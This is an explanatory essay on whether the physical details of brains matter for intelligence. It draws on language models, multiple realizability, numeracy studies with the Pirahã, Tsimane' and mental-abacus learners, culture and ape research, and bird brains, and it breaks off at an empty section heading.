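# Do the details of brain hardware matter for intelligence? The evidence from language models and other cases

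## The claim, its terms and the argument behind it

Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text. They now match or exceed people at many kinds of intellectual work, and they run on computer chips, which have no neurons. Some people conclude from this that intelligence depends mainly on how a system organises its work, what aids it uses and what it has learned, and only a little on the physical details of the brain. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether a creature or machine built very differently from us could share our mental states, and neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain's chemistry a theory of thinking needs to include.

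"Intelligence" here means what a person, an animal or a program can do. "Human-level" means matching typical or expert people on a stated task, so a system can be human-level at algebra but far below that at reading a map.

A system's ability could depend on four things. Neural hardware is the physical make-up of a brain, including its neurons, the synapses that join them, its chemistry and its wiring. Cognitive architecture is the arrangement of memory, control and processing steps, whatever material carries them out. Cognitive tools are learned or external aids to thought, such as counting words, writing or a calculator. Learned content is the facts, vocabulary and methods a system has acquired. A child doing long division uses all four. The child's neurons fire, short-term memory holds a remainder while the child recalls a times table, which is learned content, and pencil and paper keep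 the intermediate results. Without the paper, the child would do worse even though the neural hardware is the same.

Content, tools and hardware overlap. A method for long division is both content and tool, and all learning in a brain physically changes the synapses. So the claim has to be that intelligence depends on the stored pattern, which is itself physical, but mostly not on the kind of material that stores it.

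### Marr's levels

The standard vocabulary comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels in 1982. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with the example of sorting a list of names. The computational level, a rather confusing name, is the job itself. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, or merge sort, which orders small piles and then combines them. The implementation level is the physical means, which might be a laptop or a person with index cards. All the physical facts together determine the procedure, and the procedure determines the job. The reverse is not true, because many procedures do the same job and many machines can run the same procedure.

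In these terms, neural hardware belongs to the implementation level and cognitive architecture to the algorithmic level. Marr thought that hardware affects which algorithms are suitable. In a passage Rosa Cao quotes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), he says that a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, while a brain has some ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, so the brain suits procedures that do many things in parallel. Hardware can therefore influence ability by making one procedure efficient and another impractical, even when both are possible.

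Separating the levels also helps to set consciousness aside. The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated hurricane leaves the computer dry, and that a simulated brain would likewise produce no consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has explored biological alternatives to the view that consciousness is a matter of computation. Chandaria and colleagues, Seth among them, point out that a simulated calculator, unlike a simulated hurricane, really does add. Whether consciousness resembles the hurricane or the calculator is an open question. Ability looks much more like the calculator, since a sum can be correct however it was worked out. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, place the biological objections at the physical level and treat them as objections to machine experience, so someone could accept them all and still hold that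 a chip can prove theorems.

### Multiple realizability and its critics

The claim grew out of multiple realizability, the philosophical thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). Hilary Putnam put it forward in 1967 against the identity theory, which held that a sensation is a brain process in the same way that water is H2O. Putnam argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry, but their brains differ so much that they are unlikely to share one physical state of hunger. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as another example, since people rely on the hippocampus for it and bees rely on the mushroom bodies, a very different structure.

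Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974. He argued that if psychology sorts the world into kinds that cut across physical kinds, no advance in physics or chemistry will replace it. Much of the argument's appeal came from the comparison with software, since a computer can carry out the command "copy" through many different physical processes. The strongest reading, that people who study the mind neither can nor should look to neuroscience for guidance, goes well beyond multiple realizability itself. Substrate independence, the idea that *any* material would do, also goes well beyond it. Finding two materials that both work is evidence for multiple realizability, but it doesn't show whether a third would work.

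William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale challenged the evidence for multiple realizability in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999). They found that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by function and by comparing species. A science that works this way can hardly treat the brains of different animals as unrelated machines. Bechtel and Mundale also suspected a mismatch of grain, or level of detail. Philosophers describe the mental state loosely ("pain") and the brain state in fine detail, so one mental state seems to go with many brain states. If both are described loosely, a human and an octopus may share a brain state as well as pain. Their pains also differ if both are described in detail. *What is “the grain problem”?*, a post on the philosophy site The Brains Blog, raises a fair doubt about this argument. Vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision are easy to rank from coarse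 to fine, but the matching ranks of brain tissue are much less clear.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro put the burden of proof on defenders of multiple realizability. They wrote in The Brains Blog's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* that evidence for it is harder to find than most philosophers have assumed. An experiment that von Melchner and colleagues reported in 2000 shows the difficulty. They redirected ferrets' visual nerves to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see to some extent. But the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so this was not quite a case of the same ability on different hardware.

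Cao's objection focuses most directly on the hardware. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that different physical systems share psychological properties, but Cao argues that this has become much less plausible as neuroscience has advanced. Signalling in the brain depends on more than whether neurons fire. Gases such as nitric oxide diffuse through the tissue and alter signalling, and support cells called astrocytes regulate synapses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals, so the brain's energy supply and its signalling overlap. A system that did everything a brain does would have to reproduce all this at the right speed, and perhaps only something very like a brain could.

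Cao anticipates the reply that an answer is the same whether it appears on a screen or on paper. Cao accepts this for the output, but writes that it leaves open whether different materials could support the same process. Cao's objection concerns everything a working brain does. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about narrow capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter there. A language model's skill at algebra or translation is closer to a narrow capacity than to a copy of a person. Cao doesn't settle how many such skills a system can combine before the objection applies again.

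### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models use a network design from 2017, the transformer. An artificial neural network is, in effect, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

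In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions. The network computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from every vector. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each position so far, and a larger product means that more of that position's value is added to the current one. Each position's share is exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in *q* and *k*, divided by the sum of these terms over all positions so far, so the shares add up to one. In "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", a network can use this step to bring information about the trophy to the word "it". A second operation then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

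Training sets the weights, which start out random. The computer takes a human-written passage, has the network predict each next token, and scores the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one hundredth gives 4.6. Backpropagation works out which way to nudge each weight to lower the error. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts well. Developers then train it further on sample answers, people's ratings, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. In ordinary use, the weights no longer change.

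Engineers can move a finished model from one make of chip to another and get nearly the same text, apart from small differences caused by rounding, so multiple realizability is routine between computers. Computers and brains differ much more, and *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes how. A brain changes continuously and keeps track of time through its own activity, while a transformer moves in discrete steps and does not track how long anything takes. Without another program to call on, ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada. A brain holds recent events in its ongoing activity, whereas a transformer's working memory is the text, which grows by one token at each step. (Real systems store some intermediate results to save effort, but they could recompute them from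 the text.) Most operations in neural networks multiply activity by fixed weights, but attention multiplies one set of activities by another, which is at best awkward to do with neurons.

One feature of language models did come from neuroscience. Like brains, they store what they have learned in the strengths of connections between many simple units, so they cannot show that intelligence is possible without storing knowledge this way.

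### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place the argument is short.

1. Language models perform at human level on a wide range of intellectual tasks.
2. They lack most of the physical details of brains: living cells, synapses, neurotransmitters, continuous activity.
3. So those details are not necessary for human-level performance on those tasks.

The argument is valid, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Nobody disputes that chips lack neurotransmitters, but people have disagreed about whether language models really perform as well as claimed, and whether that performance amounts to intelligence.

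*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the best-known case for answering yes. The *Nature* comment, written by a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a scholar of data science and philosophy, defines general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike design. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the comment argues that we should judge machines the same way. In the University of California's report on the comment, Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The first is holding a conversation well enough to pass for human, which GPT-4.5 did 73% of the time in one 2025 test. The second is winning gold medals at academic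 olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is making revolutionary discoveries of a kind few people ever make. Chen, Belkin and colleagues held that leading models had already reached the first two.

Philosophers objected within hours. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin revived the old example of a look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible input, and so behaves perfectly with no intelligence at all. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is conceptual. Behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and we credit other people with it because we think they produce their answers in roughly the way we do. This is a serious objection to inferring intelligence from performance alone, but it gives little support to the idea that intelligence needs neural hardware.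 Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien, which presumably evolved somewhat as we did, than a machine built by an engineering team. Maudlin's criteria are a system's history and how it works, and a system without neurons could meet both.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, holds that only one of the two systems is a black box. He argues that we know language models work by statistical optimisation of token prediction, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. But it is hard to see why knowing the mechanism should count against the ability. If neuroscientists one day explain completely how a grandmaster finds a move, the move will be just as good. "Token prediction" also describes what the network was trained to do, not the procedures it learned for doing it. Bergen, one of the *Nature* four, conceded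 to Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged".

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a third reply, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, disputes the evidence. Developers can train models for benchmarks, and high scores may drop when the conditions change slightly. Different processes can also produce similar outputs. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but where the evidence was thin, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models still gave firm answers. This difference in procedure is a reason to test models under unfamiliar conditions. The essay also attributes models' solutions to open mathematical problems to rapid recombination of known techniques, but language models' later proofs have made that judgement out of date.

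Others suspect that models can only interpolate between their training examples, not go beyond them. One reader responding to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) makes this point and adds that most of what people do, including science, is interpolation too. Another, who has written a book on the subject, doubts that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples is still useful. In a space with many dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the region that the training examples cover, and researchers have found circuits inside language models that pick up a new pattern from the prompt and continue it.

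Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, made a narrower objection that does limit the argument. He pointed out that the *Nature* article starts from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and later excludes tasks that need a body. The article defends this with the example of Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. That defence may be reasonable, but the evidence cited then covers only work that people can do through text, and step 3 applies only to that work.

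The word "level" is also a problem, because it implies that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so yes and no are both fair answers to whether AI has it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that any single score is arbitrary, because there are a great many goals and environments and no principled way to weigh them against each other. They think AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and that even within one field it may combine deep insight with mistakes few people would make. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, as people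 do with optical illusions. Neither that mistake nor a high IQ score would be enough on its own to settle whether it has general ability.

The argument still holds, provided that each use of "human-level" specifies the task. But in the same paper, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's odd profile of strengths and weaknesses to last as long as its underlying design differs from ours. If they are right, how a system works affects what it can do even when its best results equal a person's, so stronger conclusions call for caution.

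### Three versions of the claim

The claim that neural details are not necessary for intelligence does not imply that they make no difference to intelligence in brains, though people who argue from language models often move from the first claim to the second. An electric car shows that a car can run without petrol, but a petrol car still needs petrol, and differences between engines still help explain why one petrol car is faster than another.

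The weak version of the claim is only that the brain's physical details are not necessary for a system to reach human level on many stated intellectual tasks. The three steps support this version, and the published objections mostly do not refute it if intelligence means performance.

The strong version holds that neural details make no difference to intelligence even in brains. Everyday experience is enough to reject it. Alcohol alters how receptors at synapses work, and an accountant who is drunk adds less accurately than when sober, despite having the same training and calculator. Alcohol may well do this harm by disturbing the procedure that the neurons carry out, as a defender could answer, but that still means the details of the neurons matter.

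The middle claim is the one worth testing. It is that, once systems have enough hardware of some suitable kind, cognitive architecture, tools and learned content explain most of the differences in what they can do, and hardware matters mainly through its speed, the resources it needs and the procedures it makes practical. The exception for resources is significant. One reader of Leiter Reports proposed comparing machines only with people who use the same energy and space, and likened the present comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight.

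The three steps give very little support to the middle claim. A language model differs from a brain in hardware, architecture and tools, and what it shares with people is mainly the content it learned from their writing. We can't infer from its success how much each of these factors contributed, and the amount of computation may also have contributed. Separating their effects requires cases in which one factor changes and the others stay nearly fixed, such as one brain with and without a tool.

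## Counting words and the abacus as tools for the same brain

Counting suits such a comparison because psychologists know fairly well what people can do with quantities before they have words for them. Infants and many animals can track three or four separate objects and estimate larger quantities, with errors that grow in proportion to the quantity. To tell nine from ten reliably, people need a further tool, usually a memorised list of number words. Some people never learn such a list, and experimenters can briefly stop others from using theirs.

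### Matching nine spools without a word for nine

The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no list of number words. Earlier researchers had translated three Pirahã words as "one", "two" and "many". In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues tested this translation with spools of thread. When they added spools one at a time, every speaker used *hói* for a single spool. When they started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used the same word for as many as six. *Hói* therefore seems to mean something like "few", and the language appears to have no word for exactly one.

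The researchers then asked fourteen adults, most of the adult population of one village, to lay out as many balloons as there were spools. In the easiest version, the spools lay in an even line, so a person could put a balloon beside each one. In other versions, the spools lay in uneven clumps, lay in a line pointing away from the person, or were hidden behind a folder before the person answered. In the hardest version, which only nine of the adults tried, the experimenter dropped the spools one by one into an opaque cup. The Pirahã were right on 54 of 56 trials with the even line, but on 24 of 56 when the line pointed away and 12 of 36 with the cup.

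Peter Gordon had run similar tests a few years earlier and had seen mistakes even when the objects were in an evenly spaced line. He argued that people without number words lack the idea of exact quantity. But Gordon used batteries on an uneven surface, and they may have rolled. The near-perfect scores with spools count against his argument, since the Pirahã evidently knew that one balloon too many was a mistake. They had trouble remembering the exact quantity in the cup while laying out balloons on the table. Frank and colleagues call number words a "cognitive technology" for remembering exact quantities.

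But the Pirahã also do not use money, units of measurement or ages in years. An adult who puts out eight balloons for nine spools may make the error because they lack the word "nine", or because they have never had much reason to care about the difference between eight and nine.

### Taking the words away from English speakers

In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) tested people who could count but were hindered from doing so. They gave the same five tasks to 35 people in and around MIT, who had to repeat a radio news broadcast aloud as they heard it, which makes it very hard to count silently. The researchers did not test a group without the broadcast, because pilot tests had convinced them that numerate adults would make almost no errors without it.

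| Arrangement of the spools | Pirahã, correct trials | English speakers repeating the news |
|---|---|---|
| Even line | 96% | 91% |
| Uneven clumps | 89% | 97% |
| Line pointing away | 43% | 86% |
| Hidden line | 43% | 84% |
| Dropped into a cup | 33% | 54% |

With the cup, people who had been counting since early childhood got nearly half the trials wrong, and the pattern of their mistakes shows that they were estimating, as the Pirahã were. The researchers divided the standard deviation of people's answers by the average, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. When people estimate, their error grows in proportion to the quantity, so the ratio stays flat. For example, a person who is typically off by 15% misses four by about half an object and twelve by nearly two. When people count, with the same small chance *a* of slipping at each of *n* objects, the standard deviation of the total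 is √(*na*(1 − *a*)). Divided by *n*, this shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the ratio falls as the numbers get larger. With the cup, the ratio stayed flat in both groups, at around 0.21 for the Pirahã and 0.14 for the English speakers.

The English speakers did far better than the Pirahã when the line pointed away or was out of sight. Afterwards they described mentally splitting the spools into small groups, pairing them off by eye, or trying to count despite the broadcast. Their ratio rose with the quantity on these tasks, as one would expect if they used an exact method until they lost track and then guessed, since losing track is more likely with more objects. They had apparently learned several methods through schooling, and the broadcast had disabled only the best one.

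Talking distracts people from any task, so the researchers ran a second experiment to test whether the loss of words had caused the errors. Fifteen people did the cup task three ways. They scored 53% when they repeated the news throughout, 66% when they repeated it only while the spools went into the cup, and 87% when they repeated it only while laying out balloons. Most of the drop in accuracy came from being unable to put the quantity into words at the start.

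A third experiment compared two kinds of distraction. Twenty-four Stanford undergraduates held either a string of consonants or a set of positions on a grid in memory while watching dots appear one at a time, then tried to produce the same number of dots. The researchers had first adjusted the two memory tasks for each student until both interfered equally with an unrelated visual search. The students got 86% right while remembering positions and 72% while remembering consonants. Their ratio fell with larger numbers in the first condition, a sign of counting, and stayed flat in the second. The researchers excluded nearly half the trials because the student failed to recall the memory items correctly, but the result held when they included them.

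Holding consonants in memory occupies part of the brain as well as blocking a tool, but holding positions on a grid also occupies part of the brain. Each student did both within about an hour, and their neurons, synapses and chemistry can hardly have changed enough in that time to turn a person who counts into one who estimates.

### How far a person can count

Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi (2022) compared people who share a culture but differ in how many number words they know. The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, have words for numbers up to 100, but many adults know only some of them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*, fifteen of the participants could count to between 6 and 20, and another fifteen could count past 40. Each participant tried to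 match the number of pebbles in a line, and the experimenters added a pebble after a correct answer and removed one after a mistake. When the line pointed away from the participant, the low counters began to lose track between 7 and 11 pebbles, and the high counters after 28.

People also began to make mistakes just below the highest number they could count to. MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* reports that someone who could count to ten began to make mistakes at eight or nine, and someone who could count to 15 at 13 or 14. Nobody was assigned to learn more or fewer number words, so people with a keener sense of exact quantity may have learned more of them. That could explain why better counters do better, but it less naturally explains why errors begin just short of the last number word a person knows.

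The low counters' results on the easy task, with the two lines side by side, fit badly with the Pirahã results. The low counters were only 70% correct above five pebbles, while the Pirahã had been nearly perfect without any number words. The Pirahã had first watched an experimenter put balloons directly in front of spools, which may have shown them the method. If so, pairing objects one to one is also a small cognitive tool, and people can learn it by watching.

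Brian Butterworth and colleagues reported an apparent counterexample in 2008. Aboriginal Australian children aged four to seven who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages that make little or no use of exact words for larger numbers, did as well on their tests as English-speaking children from Melbourne. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* notes that the Aboriginal children used spatial strategies where the Melbourne children relied on language. But the Melbourne children solved fewer than half of problems as easy as 3 + 1. Frank and colleagues reply that such a test can't show much about what number words do, because even children who have the words mostly estimate.

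The Awetý, another Amazonian people, show that exact counting doesn't require a Western school or an open-ended number system. Their language has twenty number expressions, which speakers build from words for hands and feet (the expression for twenty means "our feet are complete"). In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) gave twelve Awetý speakers and twelve Portuguese speakers matching tasks with up to twenty objects. With blocks in a line and the quantities in random order, the Awetý speakers were 96% correct and the Portuguese speakers 98%. When they had to match a series of knocks, the figures were 88% and 93%. None of the differences was statistically reliable, but groups this small could easily miss a modest one. The researchers also didn't test quantities above twenty, where accuracy should collapse, judging from the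 Tsimane' results.

Gibson told MIT News that the necessary symbols don't have to be words and could be fingers. Young, writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, gives the counters on an abacus as another example. The abacus is the better test because people can learn to use an imaginary one.

### Arithmetic on an imaginary abacus

On a Japanese-style abacus, each column stands for a decimal place and has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To show 7, a user moves the five-bead and two of the one-beads. To add 8, the user adds one bead in the tens column and takes two away from the units, since 8 is 10 − 2, and reads off 15. After enough practice, many users can do this on a mental image of the abacus, without the device. Experts who use a mental abacus dominate international calculating competitions.

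Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied children in India who had learned to calculate by picturing an abacus. The researchers wanted to know how anyone can hold such an image in mind, because people can keep only about three or four objects in visual memory at once and even a small abacus has dozens of beads. The children's mistakes, and the size of the numbers they could handle, suggested that they stored each column as a single object. They could picture only about three or four columns at once, which is close to the usual limit for objects.

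Talking badly disrupts the arithmetic of untrained students. Mental abacus users can calculate while they talk, but doing another task with their fingers disrupts their arithmetic. Brain scans fit this, since ordinary mental arithmetic engages regions for language and verbal memory, while the abacus technique engages regions for vision and space. In Marr's terms, two people adding the same numbers can do the same job with different algorithms that use different parts of the brain.

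Abacus experts chose to train, however, and may have been gifted to begin with. To address this, *Learning Mathematics in a Visuo-Spatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial at a charitable school in Vadodara, India, where more than 80% of the families earned less than $2,000 a year. The trial enrolled 204 children aged five to seven. In addition to the school's normal mathematics course, 100 were assigned to three hours a week of abacus lessons and 104 to three hours a week of extra conventional mathematics. The trial lasted three years, and 187 children provided data every year.

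After three years, the abacus group was ahead by 0.60 standard deviations on an arithmetic test the researchers had written, which puts the average abacus pupil above roughly 73% of the comparison group. Its leads on three other mathematics measures were smaller, between 0.13 and 0.28 standard deviations. When the researchers modelled growth over the whole period, the abacus reliably improved results on their own test and on one of two standard published tests. The group's lead in understanding place value was less certain.

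More than a hundred hours of practice in picturing beads made the children better at arithmetic but apparently at little else. The abacus group finished 0.14 standard deviations behind on Raven's matrices, a common puzzle test of reasoning, 0.06 behind on mentally rotating shapes and 0.05 ahead on spatial memory, all well within chance. It finished 0.26 ahead on verbal memory, but that was also compatible with chance, and most of the lead came from gains in the first year, before the children had done much work with the imaginary abacus.

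Only the children who started in the upper half for spatial memory, who could hold an average of 3.7 items, pulled ahead of those in conventional lessons. Children in the lower half, who averaged 1.9 items, gained about as much from the abacus as they would have from the extra mathematics. The researchers made this comparison after the fact and the statistical evidence for it is modest, but it makes sense, since a child who can hold two objects in mind can picture only about two abacus columns. After a later one-year trial in a US school, Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues recommended caution about short courses (*A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction*, 2018).

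However, the spatial memory test doesn't measure neural hardware alone. Children from richer families in the same region did better on it, so upbringing may well have contributed to the difference between the two halves.

### Ability as an inheritance from other people

Children learn number words and the abacus from other people, and some researchers believe people learn most of their abilities this way. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations, not from innate brainpower. They call a population that exchanges ideas a "collective brain". People in a larger and better-connected population are more likely to combine useful ideas and less likely to lose them, so the same person will look more creative there. They cite, among other evidence, an analysis of US patents from 1880 to 1940,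 in which people with the same surname patented more when they lived in counties with a greater variety of surnames. Comparing people with the same surname holds family background roughly steady, although inventive people may also move to such counties.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known argument is about lost explorers. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men into the forest of Darien in Panama against the advice of the local Cuna people, who had the same kind of brain as the explorers and had lived well there for centuries. According to *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023), Strain's men were experienced frontiersmen, but when their fishhook broke they couldn't make another that worked. They fired guns to signal to one another, but high-pitched sounds carry badly through forest, which is why the Cuna used drums. They ate a poisonous toad, and then palm nuts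 whose acid dissolved their teeth. Six had died by the time a British party found the rest, with the help of Cuna canoes and guides.

Monkeys live well there too, with much smaller brains. Strain's men had normal human intelligence, but they lacked local knowledge that no one could work out in a few weeks. Stories like this may overstate how helpless people are without instruction, since expeditions that came home well fed don't become famous, but the basic point still holds. People even benefit from knowledge they don't understand. Many traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra. When researchers asked why, the cooks said it was just their custom.

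The philosopher Magnus Vinding uses this view to challenge the suggestion that advanced AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding argues that the gap between people and chimpanzees consists mainly of symbolic language and technology that builds on itself, and that most of this gap arose after the first humans, whose brains were much like ours. A better brain alone would not have produced it. Vinding also points to the range among living people in chess, where ratings run from about 300 for an early beginner to 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen at his best, and estimates that perfect play would rate only about 700 points higher. Chess ratings measure the odds of winning, so they may not be a good measure of ability, but much of the difference between a beginner and an expert clearly comes from learning.

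Vinding grants that people beat chimpanzees at many tasks for reasons related to their brains. Henrich and Muthukrishna have even more reason to grant this. On their account, human ancestors gained some 56 billion neurons over about two million years because a larger brain could acquire and store more of what others knew. Large brains use a great deal of energy and make birth dangerous, so natural selection would not have favored them if the extra tissue had made no difference.

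### The same upbringing with a different brain

If human abilities came almost entirely from culture, an ape raised among people should acquire many of them. Several families and laboratories have tried raising one. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. In her nine months with them, she learned to obey spoken requests but never talked. Viki, a chimpanzee whom Keith and Catherine Hayes raised from infancy in the late 1940s, learned to say about four words. The ape vocal tract is poorly suited to speech, so later researchers turned to signs and symbols, or tested only comprehension. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up around people and their language, correctly carried out 72% of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. That is impressive, but the girl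 was just beginning to learn language, while Kanzi was near the limit of what he would achieve.

Learning numbers gives the most direct comparison between chimpanzees and children. Researchers in Japan taught the chimpanzee Ai to label collections with written numerals, but each new numeral took her about as much training as the last. Children start in much the same way, learning "one", then "two", "three" and "four". Then they work out how counting works and understand every number word on the list they have memorised. Ai had the same tool but did not make this leap. MIT News reports that Tsimane' children also make it, a few years later than children in industrialised societies.

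In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68% and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as following a gaze or copying a solution, the children scored about 74% and the apes only around a third. Henrich cites this work as evidence that people are specialised for learning from others. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the testers were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This objection weakens the social result, but it doesn't explain why the children had no clear lead over the chimpanzees on the physical tasks.

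Vinding goes further and says chimpanzees have better working memory than people. The claim goes back to Ayumu, Ai's son, who recalled the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did. But people later matched or beat his performance after practising the task as he had.

The ape studies show that culture could not turn just any large-brained animal into a mathematician. They are weaker evidence that the fine physical details of neurons matter, because a chimpanzee's neurons use much the same transmitters and the same kinds of synapse as ours. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' and have different proportions and connections, and these differences probably give us a different cognitive architecture. Nobody yet knows how much of the difference in ability comes from the number of neurons and how much from their arrangement.

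### Differences between people

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Squaring the correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in scores goes along with variation in volume. On this estimate, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3.6 IQ points above average. The researchers also found signs that studies with stronger correlations were more likely to be published. But volume is a very crude measure of hardware, and with a correlation this low, other physical differences, such as the quality of the connections, could matter more.

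Heritability suggests that the details of brain hardware do matter for intelligence. It is the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) compared identical and non-identical twins in a pool of 11,000 pairs and estimated the heritability of general cognitive ability at 41% at age nine and 66% at seventeen. Genetic differences presumably have much of this effect by producing slightly different brains. They can also act through experience, as when a child who enjoys reading reads more and so learns more words.

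We can infer little from a high heritability about how much a tool can improve performance. Suppose nobody in a village has number words, and everyone fails to match nine spools in a cup. If the whole village learns to count, nearly everyone will succeed, though the people who were quickest at other things before the lessons may well still be quickest afterwards. Average IQ scores in many countries similarly rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), whose work Henrich and Muthukrishna cite, analysed data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points.

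### Who can learn a tool, and what it then allows

The brain affects both who can acquire a tool and what they can then do with it. The extreme cases fit a simpler account, in which the brain determines who can acquire the tool and the tool determines what they achieve. Ai never learned the principle behind the numerals despite years of teaching, and Strain's men had no fishhook even though they had good brains. In Vadodara, children with weak spatial memory did learn to use the abacus, but they learned it less well and gained nothing extra from it. Even after the lessons are over, the brain limits how the tool can be used, because a mental abacus can have no more columns than its user can picture.

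Tools also change how much the brain matters. A wooden abacus keeps the columns in place, so people with poor memories can use it to do sums they couldn't do in their heads. A tool that suits one brain may not suit another. For example, a pupil who can't picture beads may still be good at reciting number facts.

For exact counting among people, the evidence supports the middle claim well. Having number words or another set of symbols determines whether someone can match nine objects from memory, while differences between healthy adult brains seem to affect mainly how quickly and accurately they do it. When every child in a classroom gets the same lessons, differences in memory explain more of the variation in performance because the lessons no longer vary. The difference in exact counting between people and chimpanzees comes almost entirely from their brains. The middle claim therefore depends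 heavily on the qualification "once systems have enough hardware of some suitable kind". These experiments can't show how wide the range of suitable hardware is, since every brain tested was a primate brain with a cortex built on the same plan.

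## Crows and parrots, which reason without a mammal's cortex

Birds widen that range because they lack a mammal's cortex. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago and probably had none of the advanced skills that some birds now share with apes, so birds and apes seem to have acquired those skills independently. Birds are also a cleaner test than language models in one respect. Language models may succeed partly because they learned from writing that human brains produced, an explanation that doesn't apply to birds.

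### A forebrain made of clusters

Anatomists call the outer part of the forebrain the pallium. In mammals, most of it is cortex, a sheet of neurons with six layers. In birds, it is a group of dense clusters of neurons. Anatomists once thought most of these clusters were an overgrown version of the basal ganglia, deep structures they associated with instinct, and doubted that birds could do much thinking. They named the clusters accordingly and corrected the names only in the early 2000s.

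Bird brains are also laid out differently. People rely on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to keep a goal in mind and hold back an impulse. According to the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, birds have a region that works similarly, the nidopallium caudolaterale, but it lies towards the back of the forebrain. Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder (2015) recorded from this region while carrion crows judged whether two displays had the same number of dots. Some neurons responded most to a particular number and less to nearby numbers, much as neurons do in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

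### Saving a tool for later

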